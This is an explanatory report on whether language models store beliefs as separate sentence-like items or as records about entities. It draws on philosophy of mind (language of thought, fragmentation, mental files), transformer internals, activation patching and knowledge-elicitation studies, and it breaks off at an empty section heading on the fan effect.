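# Whether language models store beliefs as separate sentences or as records about entities

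## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Language models answer questions about millions of people, places and things, and their answers often fit together as if the models held beliefs. How a model stores whatever lies behind those answers is an open question. One view, sentence storage, is that the model stores each believed claim as a separate item, like a line on a list. A second view is that the model keeps an entity record, which philosophers call a mental file, for each person, place or thing, and that this record holds the thing's properties together. A third view is that neither description fits a neural network.

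Suppose a model correctly states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that she won two Nobel Prizes. Under sentence storage, it has one item for her birthplace and another for her prizes. The claim "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" is a conjunction, and the two claims it joins are its conjuncts. If the model stores the conjunction at all, it does so as a third item. Nothing in the format ties that item to the other two, so the model could lose the item for her birthplace and keep the conjunction.

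A model that stores beliefs as entity records, rather than as separate sentences, has a single record for Marie Curie. The record lists her birthplace as Warsaw and her number of Nobel Prizes as two. The model doesn't need to store the conjunction "Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" separately, because it has the conjunction once it reads both entries. Removing the birthplace entry also removes the conjunction.

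A defender of sentence storage can reasonably reply that the model stores only the two conjuncts and joins them when a question requires it. This reply makes the two views harder to tell apart by questioning the model, but they still differ on whether the two facts have anything in common in storage beyond both being about Curie.

### What counts as a belief

In this report, a belief is a state that makes a model treat a claim as true across many uses. If a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", that is weak evidence of a belief, because the model may have learned only that string of words. The evidence is stronger if the model also identifies the error in a biography that gives her birthplace as Paris, and directs a traveller who wants to see where she was born to Warsaw. This definition does not require the belief to be true or the model to be conscious.

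Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability, some for a decision, some offering a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their model is

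logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the language model takes the action, logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants fitted to each prompt. As *z* rises, the chance of the action moves steadily in one direction. Smolin and Wilder interpreted *z* as the model's degree of belief, inferred it from some of the answers, and used it to predict the others.

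For highly capable models this worked well. The predictions ordered held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Results were much worse for weaker models. This gives good reason, at least for strong models, to treat a belief as something that underlies many answers rather than as any one of them. The test was narrow, though. Each case had only two possible states, and the model judged between them using information in the prompt instead of recalling a fact such as where Curie was born.

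The test also does not show how a model stores any beliefs it has. It helps to separate the questions of whether a model has beliefs, what a given belief represents as true (its content), and in what format the model stores it.

People who disagree about whether models have beliefs often disagree about what belief is. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys views ranging from critics who think it is a category error to apply the word to a model, to philosophers who would apply it based on behaviour alone. The behavioural approach has a long history, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves just as a human would. Many people would say he has beliefs about tax deadlines without knowing anything about what goes on in his head. If they are right, we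 can establish that Rudolfo has beliefs without learning what format they take. *How Beliefs are like Colors* (Curry, 2021) gives a related warning against confusing the beliefs that people attribute to one another in daily life with the inner states that cognitive scientists posit.

Beliefs with the same content can also be stored in different formats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary organism with one internal state that indicates P and another that indicates P and Q. If what the second state represents is true, what the first represents must be true too, but the two states need not share any parts, and neither needs to be built from the other. If P is about Curie's birthplace and Q is about her prizes, the organism is an extreme case of sentence storage. Another organism could have beliefs with exactly the same content but build the second state from the first,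 or read both from a single record.

This report is about the format in which language models store beliefs. Discussing format requires a working assumption about the other two questions, and the definition above provides one that people with quite different theories of mind can accept for the sake of argument.

### Stored and active beliefs

At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and call it occurrent while the person is thinking it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), which treats beliefs as attitudes to propositions, applies this distinction to neural networks. Dispositional beliefs would be in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Occurrent beliefs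 would be in the activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each text. This report uses the plainer words "stored" for dispositional beliefs and "active" for occurrent ones.

It matters whether a piece of evidence concerns the beliefs stored in a model's weights or the beliefs active while it processes a prompt. A model might store Curie's birthplace and her prizes as unrelated items in its weights but still bring them together in its activations whenever her name comes up. A belief may also be active without being stored, as when a prompt introduces an invented chemist and the model answers questions about her.

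### How a transformer processes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching these ideas to non-experts, notes that the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. The vector that the model keeps at a token's position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

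A layer has two components. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, it forms a query, a vector representing the kind of information needed there, and compares the query with a key at every position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more information attention copies from that key's position. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class".

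Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In "Marie Curie was born in", the vector at "Curie" therefore cannot depend on the words "was born in", so the model computes it without knowing whether the sentence concerns her birthplace, her prizes or her husband. If that vector contains both Warsaw and the two prizes, the model has gathered several of her properties from her name alone.

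The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector, passes it through a function that lets strong signals through and suppresses weak ones, and shrinks it back to its original size. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how such a layer could recall facts, treating the Golden Gate Bridge as a direction in the space of possible vectors. When the vector points strongly that way, the layer might add 0.9 times a "San Francisco" direction, 1.0 times a "completed in 1937" direction and 0.8 times a "designed by Joseph Strauss" direction. The numbers are invented for illustration. The example is useful because it fits both views. One trigger brings up all three facts together, as a record would, but each fact could come from its own set of weights, as in a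 list of separate sentences.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples so that these predictions improve. Nobody specifies which format the network should use for facts.

### Activation patching and probes

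Researchers can test what a vector inside a model does by replacing it and checking whether the model's answer changes, a method called activation patching. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues give, the model predicts "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector was enough to produce the change. Researchers repeat the swap across layers and positions to find where it changes the answer.

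One could repeat the same procedure with Curie's vector, copying it from her name to Einstein's in "Albert Einstein was born in" and checking whether the answer changes from "Ulm" to "Warsaw". One could then copy the same vector into a question about how many Nobel Prizes Einstein won, and check whether the answer changes from one to two. If both answers change, the vector might have held both facts, or it might have held only a mark of who the sentence is about, which later layers used to look up each fact separately. It would take further experiments to tell which.

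Failed swaps are even harder to interpret. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because a component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Its main case is a task in which GPT-2, a small, older model, has to supply the indirect object of a sentence. Some components score low because others are already doing the same job, and they take over when a researcher disables those others. Results also depend on the direction of the swap. Researchers can put a vector from the altered prompt into the original run, or the reverse, and rank the components by their effect each way. When the two prompts differed by a single word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2's smallest version. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger version. Patching results are therefore most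 trustworthy when the prompts are similar, and a swap that changes nothing does not show that the component is inactive.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner would test whether the model uses it by intervening on the activations.

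### What depends on the format

How a language model stores beliefs is interesting in itself, and it also affects several practical questions, starting with how much we can infer from one answer about another. Suppose a model gives Curie's birthplace correctly. If it stores a record about her, we should be somewhat more confident that it knows about her prizes, since her name has evidently retrieved the record. If it stores separate sentences, the two facts are independent as far as storage goes, and we need to check each one.

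There is evidence that even very closely related statements need to be checked separately. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined about 100 million statements about some 6 million entities, which several of them had earlier helped to collect from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, yet only 16 percent of the statements about spouses appeared in both directions. Some of the gaps could have come from the way the statements were collected, so the researchers took 100 of the one-sided cases and asked the model for the missing half. It gave the right partner 9 percent of the time. Because these cases were chosen for having a missing half, the figure doesn't estimate how well the model does on marriages in general. It does show that "A's spouse is B" can be a poor guide to what the model will answer about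 B. This result is consistent with both views. The model might store the statement as a sentence it can retrieve only from A's name, or as an entry in A's record with no matching entry in B's.

The two forms of storage should also respond differently to corrections. Suppose a model wrongly places Curie's birth in Paris and its developer changes the answer to Warsaw. If the model answers every question about her origins from one entry, all those answers should now be correct. If it has separate items for her city of birth, her country of birth, and her birthplace combined with her prizes, some of them may still contain the old answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast between maps and sentences. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, whereas rewriting one sentence about the mountain leaves the other sentences unchanged until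 someone works out the consequences.

However, a change that spreads beyond the training text doesn't by itself show how a model stores beliefs. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained ten models on immediate reactions that stem from one core belief. The models' choices shifted towards that belief well beyond the reactions in the training text. In roles that the training had not covered, the shift was 44 to 88 percent as large. The training may have changed one shared item, or it may just as well have pushed many separate items in the same direction, since all the text came from a single belief.

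Finally, format affects whether anyone could write down everything a model believes. Chalmers sets "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's relevant attitudes, as a long-term research goal. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a tool that already makes more modest lists. The tool prompts a model for everything it knows about one entity, in statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and then repeats the request for each new entity mentioned in the answers. A run on Germany, starting from Berlin, ended naturally after 6.3 days with 223,237 statements about 29,423 entities. The tool offers them both as a database of single statements and as one page per entity, but its designers chose that arrangement, so it is not evidence of how the model stores them.

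Giordano and colleagues call such a collection a "lower bound" on what the model holds, partly because the wording of the request affects what the model produces. The same model produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English. Better prompting might narrow that gap. A deeper obstacle is that one belief seems to bring infinitely many others with it. Anyone who believes that Curie won two Nobel Prizes would seem to believe that she won fewer than three, fewer than four, and so on. No finite store has a separate item for each. An entity record avoids the problem in this case, since one entry covers them all. Defenders of sentence storage usually answer that only some beliefs are explicit, with an item of their own, and that the rest are implicit, meaning that the believer can derive them quickly from the explicit ones. On that answer, one could in principle list every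 stored item but not every belief. There is also no sharp line between what the model believes and what it could merely work out, because quickness comes in degrees.

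## The case for separate sentences

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Hartry Field both published versions of the idea that beliefs are sentences inside the believer in 1978, long before today's language models. On their view, someone who believes that Curie was born in Warsaw has a certain relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that proponents mean the sentence is literally "written" in the believer's head.

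Fodor and Field disagreed about which language the sentence is in. Fodor proposed a language of thought, an inborn code that all members of a species share. Field tentatively preferred the language the believer speaks. Stich (1983) observes in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* that Field's view makes it unclear what to say about babies and animals, which seem to have beliefs but speak no language.

Stich doubted the whole approach, but he first made the best case for it that he could. He imagines a tiny screen in the head, covered with English sentences. For these to be the person's beliefs, they would have to match what the person believes, change when the beliefs change, and play a causal role. Suppose a device scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". If we cover up "Sven is an Italian" and the new sentence no longer appears, the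 covered sentence was a cause of the inference. Researchers who patch activations in a language model reason in much the same way.

The view is attractive mainly because it explains several familiar facts about belief at once. One is that reports of belief behave like quotations. Suppose Bart is the president of Yale. David may believe that Bart is a spy without believing that the president of Yale is a spy. If beliefs are inner sentences, David can have one of these sentences in his head without the other, just as one can be written on a blackboard without the other. The view also explains inference. Someone who believes that all Italians love pasta, and learns that everyone at Sven's party is Italian, will probably conclude that everyone there loves pasta. The same pattern occurs with any subject, provided the beliefs have the right logical form, and sentences are the clearest examples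 of things that have logical form. Stich adds that a machine that processes sentences according to their form is not mysterious, since digital computers do roughly that.

### The belief box and shared parts

Philosophers often describe this view with the metaphor of a "belief box". A person believes whatever sentences are in the belief box, and wants whatever is in the desire box to be true. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), who defend inner sentences, think the separate boxes serve to distinguish an attitude from the sentence, since a person can believe, doubt or hope the same thing. They think it is a misreading to treat the metaphor as a theory of memory on which all our beliefs are stored together. The metaphor is compatible with a very simple memory or a very complicated one.

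One could therefore accept all of Fodor's theory without knowing whether a language model stores sentences in one list, in a thousand lists, or in groups according to whom they are about. Sentence storage adds a claim about memory, which needs its own evidence.

The best-known argument for inner sentences is that thoughts share parts. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example, the thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share the concept of a tiger, which is why both are about the same animals. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* summarises Fodor's 1987 version, which starts from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This would be a coincidence if each thought were an unstructured whole, but we should expect it if people build both thoughts from "John", "Mary" and "x loves y".

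In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this feature of thought systematicity and used it to argue against connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units, the ancestors of today's language models. They concluded that the mind is not such a network at the level of thoughts, although a network might run a system of structured symbols.

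Systematicity is about which thoughts someone can have, whether or not they believe them. GPT-4.1's failure to reverse many of its own claims about marriages is therefore not a counterexample, as long as it can understand the reversed claims. For the same reason, the argument does little to show that beliefs are stored separately. Suppose a model has a symbol for Curie that recurs in every thought about her. The model might store that symbol in each of many sentences, or only once, at the head of a record. Either arrangement would explain why it can combine "Curie" with new properties.

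### Why a conjunction is a separate item

If beliefs are stored as separate sentences, what a person explicitly believes depends on which whole sentences they have stored as beliefs. A part of a stored sentence need not be something the person believes. For example, someone can believe "Curie was born in Warsaw or Curie was born in Paris" without believing "Curie was born in Paris". Likewise, storing "Curie was born in Warsaw and Curie won two Nobel Prizes" as a belief does not by itself store "Curie was born in Warsaw" as a belief, even though the first sentence contains the second.

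To infer A from "A and B", some process has to detect that "and" joins the two halves and then produce A as a separate item. To infer "A and B" from its parts, the process has to find both A and B and join them. These inferences are about as easy as any, but each can still fail to happen.

A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, not counting conjunctions of three or more. Defenders of sentence storage should therefore expect a model to store only a few conjunctions common in its training text as sentences of their own, perhaps "Curie discovered polonium and radium".

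### Testing whether a belief is stored or inferred

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that we can find out which claims a person has stored by timing their judgments. Suppose someone has stored the belief that there are eight planets but has never considered whether there are fewer than 127. Other things being equal, activating a stored sentence should take less time than making an inference, so the person should be quicker to judge that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are replying to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doubts that such questions about belief always have a yes-or-no answer.

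Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum acknowledge that other things are often not equal. Remembering an old password may take longer than working out whether there are more atoms in the universe than there have been Presidents Bush. So a slow answer is not enough to show that someone made an inference. The test needs pairs of claims that are otherwise as similar as possible.

Reaction time reveals little about whether a language model retrieved an answer or inferred it. A standard transformer sends every token through the same layers, however hard the question is, so a one-word answer takes about as long either way. One substitute would be the number of layers the model needs to reach the answer. Researchers can convert the vector at each layer into word probabilities, as the model itself does after the last layer, and find the first layer where the right answer is the most probable. An inferred answer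 should generally appear later than the stored answer it depends on. Another substitute would be the number of reasoning steps. If a model can confirm one claim immediately but gets another right only after writing out its reasoning, it probably inferred the second.

The password problem affects these measures too. An obscure stored fact may emerge at a later layer than an easy inference from a famous one, and a model that tends to reason at length may write several lines before stating something it could have retrieved immediately. Testing what the answer depends on would be more informative. While a model judges whether there are fewer than nine planets, one could replace the vector that carries "eight" with one that carries "ten". If the answer changes from yes to no, it depended on the number of planets. If the answer stays the same, the model may store "fewer than nine" as a separate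 item, or other components may have compensated for the swap.

### Fragmentation

If beliefs are separate items, a person could hold several that contradict one another without noticing. The philosopher David Lewis gives the standard example in *Logic for Equivocators*. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

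Lewis argued in 1982 that he had believed each of the three claims but never their conjunction. His beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One included the direction of the street and another the direction of the railway, while both included the claim that the two were parallel. Once he brought the fragments together, he decided instead that both ran northeast–southwest.

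On this account, inferring "A and B" from A and B is riskier than inferring A from "A and B", because the first inference has two premises, which may come from different fragments, while the second has only one. We might therefore expect a fragmented model to accept two claims and reject their conjunction more often than it accepts a conjunction and rejects one of the claims in it. That pattern would be weak evidence of fragmentation, though, because ordinary uncertainty predicts it too. A model that is 80 percent confident of one claim and 70 percent confident of an unrelated one should be only 56 percent confident of both.

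Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that human beliefs in general are fragmented. They oppose the popular picture of a web of belief, in which everything a person believes belongs to one connected network. They break each view down into five claims:

| | Single web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One database | Many stores, each accessible on its own |
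| Revision | Sensitive to the whole set of beliefs | Normally within one fragment at a time |
| Contradictions | Every other belief adjusts to remain consistent | Can persist between fragments, but not within one |
| Copies | One of each belief | Possibly several, in different fragments |
| Beliefs that are hardest to change | Those that would force the most other changes | Those with the most copies |

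Much of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence is about people who keep using information they know has been withdrawn. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and for some participants the next message retracted this. Over 90 percent of these participants could later recall the correction. Yet 90 percent of those who saw a correction still brought up the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire, for instance by blaming the toxic fumes on burning paint. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by proposing that people stored the original claim and the correction in different fragments, and that different questions led them to retrieve different fragments.

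Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a study by Vul and Pashler, who asked people to guess quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that each guess drew on a different fragment. This evidence seems less convincing than the fire experiment, because averaging two noisy readings from a single store would also reduce the error.

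The evidence strongly suggests that people don't use everything they know each time they answer a question. It is less clear whether they have separate stores or one store that they search badly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between these, and say that they have "absolutely no idea" how to investigate whether a given failure comes from poor search or poor organisation. Researchers have a better chance of finding out with a language model, because they can inspect and change its weights and activations.

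Fragmentation also leaves open whether a fragment's contents are separate sentences. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people find fragments by their headings, and that a heading is usually the place where the person learned something. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert would store it under "Bar Bert". Other concepts can become headings if they matter enough to the person, as "warbler" might for a birdwatcher. A fragment with the heading "Marie Curie" would be much like an entity record, even if it stored each fact as a separate sentence.

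Some philosophers accept fragmentation but reject inner sentences. Lewis left open whether his beliefs were fragmented because of how he stored them or how he used them. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, shows how to describe the Princeton case with sets of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. One set contains only worlds where the street and the railway both run north–south, and the other only worlds where both run east–west. Each set is consistent, and Lewis relied on one when he was on the street and on the other when he was near the railway. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that such descriptions restate a person's behaviour without explaining it, whereas separate stores would explain why the contradiction survived.

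Egan worries instead that we could account for any behaviour by adding a new fragment for every situation. This is a real danger with language models, whose answers often vary with the wording of a question. If every prompt had its own fragment, the model would have no beliefs, since a belief has to hold across many uses.

### Sentence storage in a transformer

The simplest way to apply the view to a transformer is to start with facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). Sentence storage then becomes the claim that the model has one retrievable item for each subject-relation pair:

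(Curie, birthplace) → Warsaw

(Curie, number of Nobel Prizes) → two

The obvious place to look for separately stored sentences is the MLP layers, which some researchers interpret as key-value memories, where a matching pattern triggers a stored output. If beliefs are stored this way, it should be possible to remove the one about Curie's birthplace without affecting those about her prizes. If the trigger includes the relation as well as the name, the model can retrieve "Warsaw" only after processing something like "was born in", not at the word "Curie".

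This translation is loose, partly because it covers only simple facts. "All Italians love pasta" and "Curie was not born in Paris" do not fit the format. Conjunctions do not fit either, so the translation doesn't show how a model would store "A and B" as a third item. It also assumes that a stored item is either retrievable or not. Egan describes a woman called Lucille who cannot name the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it is Gretl. The same information answers both questions, but she can retrieve it only when she hears the name. A model might likewise retrieve its stored item for Curie's birthplace in response to some prompts and not others.

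A stored triple need not have the syntax of a sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a system with combinatorial syntax has both simple representations and compound ones whose ultimate parts are the simple ones. We write "(Curie, birthplace)" as a compound, but the pattern that triggers the fact in the model might have no part that stands for Curie. The model would then store its facts separately, but not as sentences, and the argument from systematicity would not support this kind of storage. However, Aydede argues in *Language of Thought* that some neural networks could have a language of thought without stringing symbols together. A vector that combined "Curie" and "birthplace" in a regular way might therefore qualify as an inner sentence, if the model could use each part.

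The triple also leaves out the attitude, which the belief box was meant to represent. A model trained on a novel in which Curie is born in Paris might store (Curie, birthplace, Paris) without treating it as true outside the story, in which case the triple would not be a belief.

Finally, it is hard to say what a stored item means, which was one of Stich's own doubts about inner sentences. He imagines a man called Otto, whose inner screen shows "It's raining" whenever it starts to snow, and who opens his umbrella only when the screen shows "It's snowing". When the screen shows "It's raining", Otto believes that it is snowing, because of how the sentence is connected to what he sees, says and does. Stich also points out that if we could match brain states to sentences however we liked, any state could count as any sentence. Similarly, a researcher is justified in labelling a vector "Curie was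 born in Warsaw" only if the model uses the vector as one would use that belief.

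## The case for records kept by entity

If beliefs are inner sentences, learning something should mean adding a sentence to the store. In 1974 the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that this is wrong in some cases. Suppose a reader knows of Marie Curie from a book about radioactivity and of Maria Skłodowska from a history of Warsaw, and then discovers that they are the same woman. Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, describes the imaginary machine that Strawson used to explain what changes in such a person's mind. The machine keeps one card for each person or thing it has information about. When it is told that Curie is Skłodowska, it copies everything from both cards onto a new card headed with both names and throws the old ones away. If both cards listed her as a physicist, the new card needs that entry only once, so the machine has fewer entries even though it has gained information.

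These cards were an early form of the mental file. Paul Grice had already written in 1969 about "dossiers", sets of descriptions that someone takes to fit the same thing. François Recanati developed the idea into a detailed theory in his book *Mental Files* (2012). He prefers to think of a file as a container, which, unlike a set, remains the same thing even if it loses everything in it.

### One person, two files

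A reader opens a file when she first comes across the name "Marie Curie" and adds to it as she reads on. In 1980, John Perry used files to explain how a belief can last. He compared them to cards that a teacher makes for each student on the first day of class. One card says that the student "has on a red sweater", and later that day the teacher changes this to "once wore a red sweater". The sentence is different, but the teacher is still using the same card for the same student, and Perry thinks this is why the later belief continues the earlier one.

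A file can contain mistakes. If the book on radioactivity gives Curie's birthplace as Paris, a reader who believes it has a false entry about Curie, not a true entry about some Parisian. According to Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity* (2014), what a file is about depends on where its information comes from, not on whom the information fits best.

The same reader opens a second file when she learns that Maria Skłodowska worked as a governess. She knows that Curie won two Nobel Prizes, but she can't conclude that a former governess did until she learns that Curie and Skłodowska are the same woman. Strawson would then have her merge the files. Recanati thinks that people more often link them, which keeps both files but lets information pass between them. A link is easy to undo, so it suits someone who is only fairly sure that two files are about the same thing. Recanati makes an exception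 for what he calls encyclopedia entries, long-lasting files that collect information about a thing from any source. Each thing should have only one, so merging duplicates makes sense. These are also the files most like the entity records that a language model might have.

A thinker sometimes has to split a file that mixes facts about two people. For example, a careless reader might put facts about Marie Curie and her daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie, who was also a chemist, in one file. On discovering the mistake, the reader has to open a new file and decide which entries to move. The reader couldn't tell where to put an entry with only the words "won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry", because both women won one.

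### Trading on identity

The main argument for files concerns a very simple inference:

Curie was born in Warsaw.

Curie won two Nobel Prizes.

So someone born in Warsaw won two Nobel Prizes.

In general, a thinker infers "something is both F and G" from "a is F" and "a is G". John Campbell called this "trading on identity" in 1987, because the thinker relies on the two premises being about the same thing without stating that as a premise. If the second premise used the name "Skłodowska" instead of "Curie", the inference would need a third premise, that Curie is Skłodowska.

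Campbell showed that treating "Curie is Curie" as a hidden premise of the short version leads to a regress. If each occurrence of the name gets its own number, the stated premises are "Curie₁ was born in Warsaw" and "Curie₂ won two Nobel Prizes", and the hidden premise is "Curie₃ is Curie₄". The hidden premise connects the other two only if Curie₁ is Curie₃ and Curie₂ is Curie₄. That requires two more premises, each with new occurrences of the name, and so on without end. At some point, the thinker must treat two thoughts as being about the same person without a further premise.

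A file explains how the mind connects two facts about the same person. Both facts are in the file, and the mind treats everything in one file as being about one thing. Kent Bach, writing in 1987, also noted that files require fewer beliefs. Ten beliefs about Curie form 45 pairs, and it is hard to believe that anyone stores 45 more beliefs, one for each pair, that both concern the same woman. Goodman regards the regress as the more basic problem, since even a few extra beliefs of this kind wouldn't connect the facts.

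Michael Murez and Gregory Bochner objected that the explanation is circular, because the reader must already take a new fact to be about Curie in order to put it in the Curie file. Recanati replies that, at least for the simplest files, such as those that collect what someone sees of an object, the cognitive system sorts the information without the person judging anything. This reply has less force against Murez's version of the objection, which concerns files that people fill by making judgments. The reply seems more promising for a language model. If training leads a network to process "Marie Curie" and "Madame Curie" in the same way, nothing in the network has to judge beforehand that the names belong to one woman.

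A file would stop the regress, but so would a repeated symbol. As Goodman notes, ordinary and formal languages show that two claims are about the same thing by using the same name in both. A mind that stored separate inner sentences could do this too, provided it treated every occurrence of its symbol for Curie as standing for the same person. The argument therefore rules out a mind in which the two beliefs have nothing in common except that both are about Curie, but it leaves open whether the mind uses a file or a repeated symbol.

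### Files and indexed lists

A critic could say that a file is just a list of sentences indexed by name. The "Curie file" would then be whatever sentences the mind retrieves for the name "Curie".

Some defenders of files would give up the idea that a file is a container. Goodman and Aidan Gray proposed in 2022 that the theory needs "mental filing without mental files", meaning that the mind sorts its representations by what they are about but does not put them inside anything. Strawson had already offered a second picture alongside the cards, in which each person or thing is a dot on something like a railway map. Lines run from Caesar's dot to "was bald" and, by way of "loved", to the dot for Brutus. This map does everything the cards do without storing anything inside the dots.

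The important distinction is whether each sentence has its own copy of Curie's name or all the facts are attached to a single item for her. An indexed list with a single shared item is effectively an entity record, and it should behave differently from a list of copies in several ways.

Records kept by entity take less work to update when two names turn out to refer to the same person. When the reader learns that Curie is Skłodowska, she can link the two records once, and everything she knows under either name becomes available under both. If she stores separate sentences, each with its own copy of the name, she must rewrite them one by one, or remember that the names refer to the same person and use that as a premise every time.

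Another test is whether facts about an entity are lost together. Losing a shared record for Curie would remove her birthplace, prizes and husband at once, whereas separate sentences could be lost one at a time. The test is hard to apply because a fact can remain stored after one way of retrieving it is lost. Someone who can say nothing about Curie when given her name, but answers "Marie Curie" when asked who discovered polonium, still has that fact.

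If beliefs are stored as records about entities, mistakes about who is who should also come in groups. A reader who keeps a single record for Marie Curie and her daughter will tend to mix up their birthplaces, husbands and prizes together. A reader who stores separate sentences could credit Marie with her daughter's 1935 prize and get everything else right. Researchers can look for grouped errors when a language model confuses two people with similar names.

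Storing properties in one record does not strictly require that they be lost together, though. Psychologists use the term "object file" for a short-lived record that the visual system keeps of an object, such as a ball, as it moves. Green and Quilty-Dunn (2021), in *What Is an Object File?*, argue that these files consist of separate symbols for separate features, and that different kinds of features, such as colour and shape, occupy separate memory slots within the file. Someone could then forget the ball's colour and remember its shape. If records about people are similar, a model could lose Curie's birthplace and keep her prizes even though it has a record for her. The loss of a single property would therefore be consistent with either view, and only the loss of many at once would favour records. Quilty-Dunn can consistently also defend inner sentences, as described above, because the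 contents of a file can have the form of sentences.

The file view also doesn't make clear where some beliefs are stored. "Marie Curie married Pierre Curie" might belong in her file, his file or both. Goodman and Gray point out that the choice should affect how people think, and that philosophers have rarely looked for such effects. Strawson's machine writes such facts on both cards. If GPT-4.1 has records, its failure to reverse many of its own statements about marriages suggests that it does not reliably store a marriage in both spouses' records.

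Other beliefs are not about any particular thing the believer keeps track of. In 1990 Graeme Forbes described someone who believes that the official winner of the next election will be the candidate with the most votes. That person has nobody in mind, so they have no reason to open a file. Robin Jeshion, who defends files, accepts that thoughts like this occur on their own. So even on her view, a mind would contain both records and separate sentences.

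### Combined sentences that nobody heard

In 1971 the psychologists John Bransford and Jeffery Franks tested whether people remember sentences or what the sentences jointly describe. They wrote four complex sentences, such as "The ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly which was on the table". Each combined four simple facts. In this example, the ants were in the kitchen, they ate the jelly, the jelly was sweet, and it was on the table. Participants heard 24 sentences, six based on each complex sentence, and each expressed only one, two or three of its four facts.

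The participants then judged whether they had heard each sentence before, and how sure they were. They were most confident about the sentences that combined all the facts, which they had never heard, and less confident the fewer facts a sentence contained. *The abstraction of linguistic ideas* (Bransford and Franks, 1972) concludes from this and related studies that the sentence is a unit for communicating ideas and not a unit of memory.

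This result is awkward for the view that people keep each sentence as they hear it. It's less of a problem for the view that people store beliefs as inner sentences, because the listeners might have joined the facts and stored the result. Alternatively, they might have kept every sentence and judged each new one by how much of it seemed familiar. The complete sentence would then seem most familiar, since it overlaps with everything they heard from that set.

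Even if the listeners did pool the facts, they may not have done so by entity. The facts concern ants, jelly, a kitchen and a table, which are all connected by a single scene. Evidence for entity records would need to be more specific, such as listeners combining facts about the jelly from unrelated events.

### The fan effect

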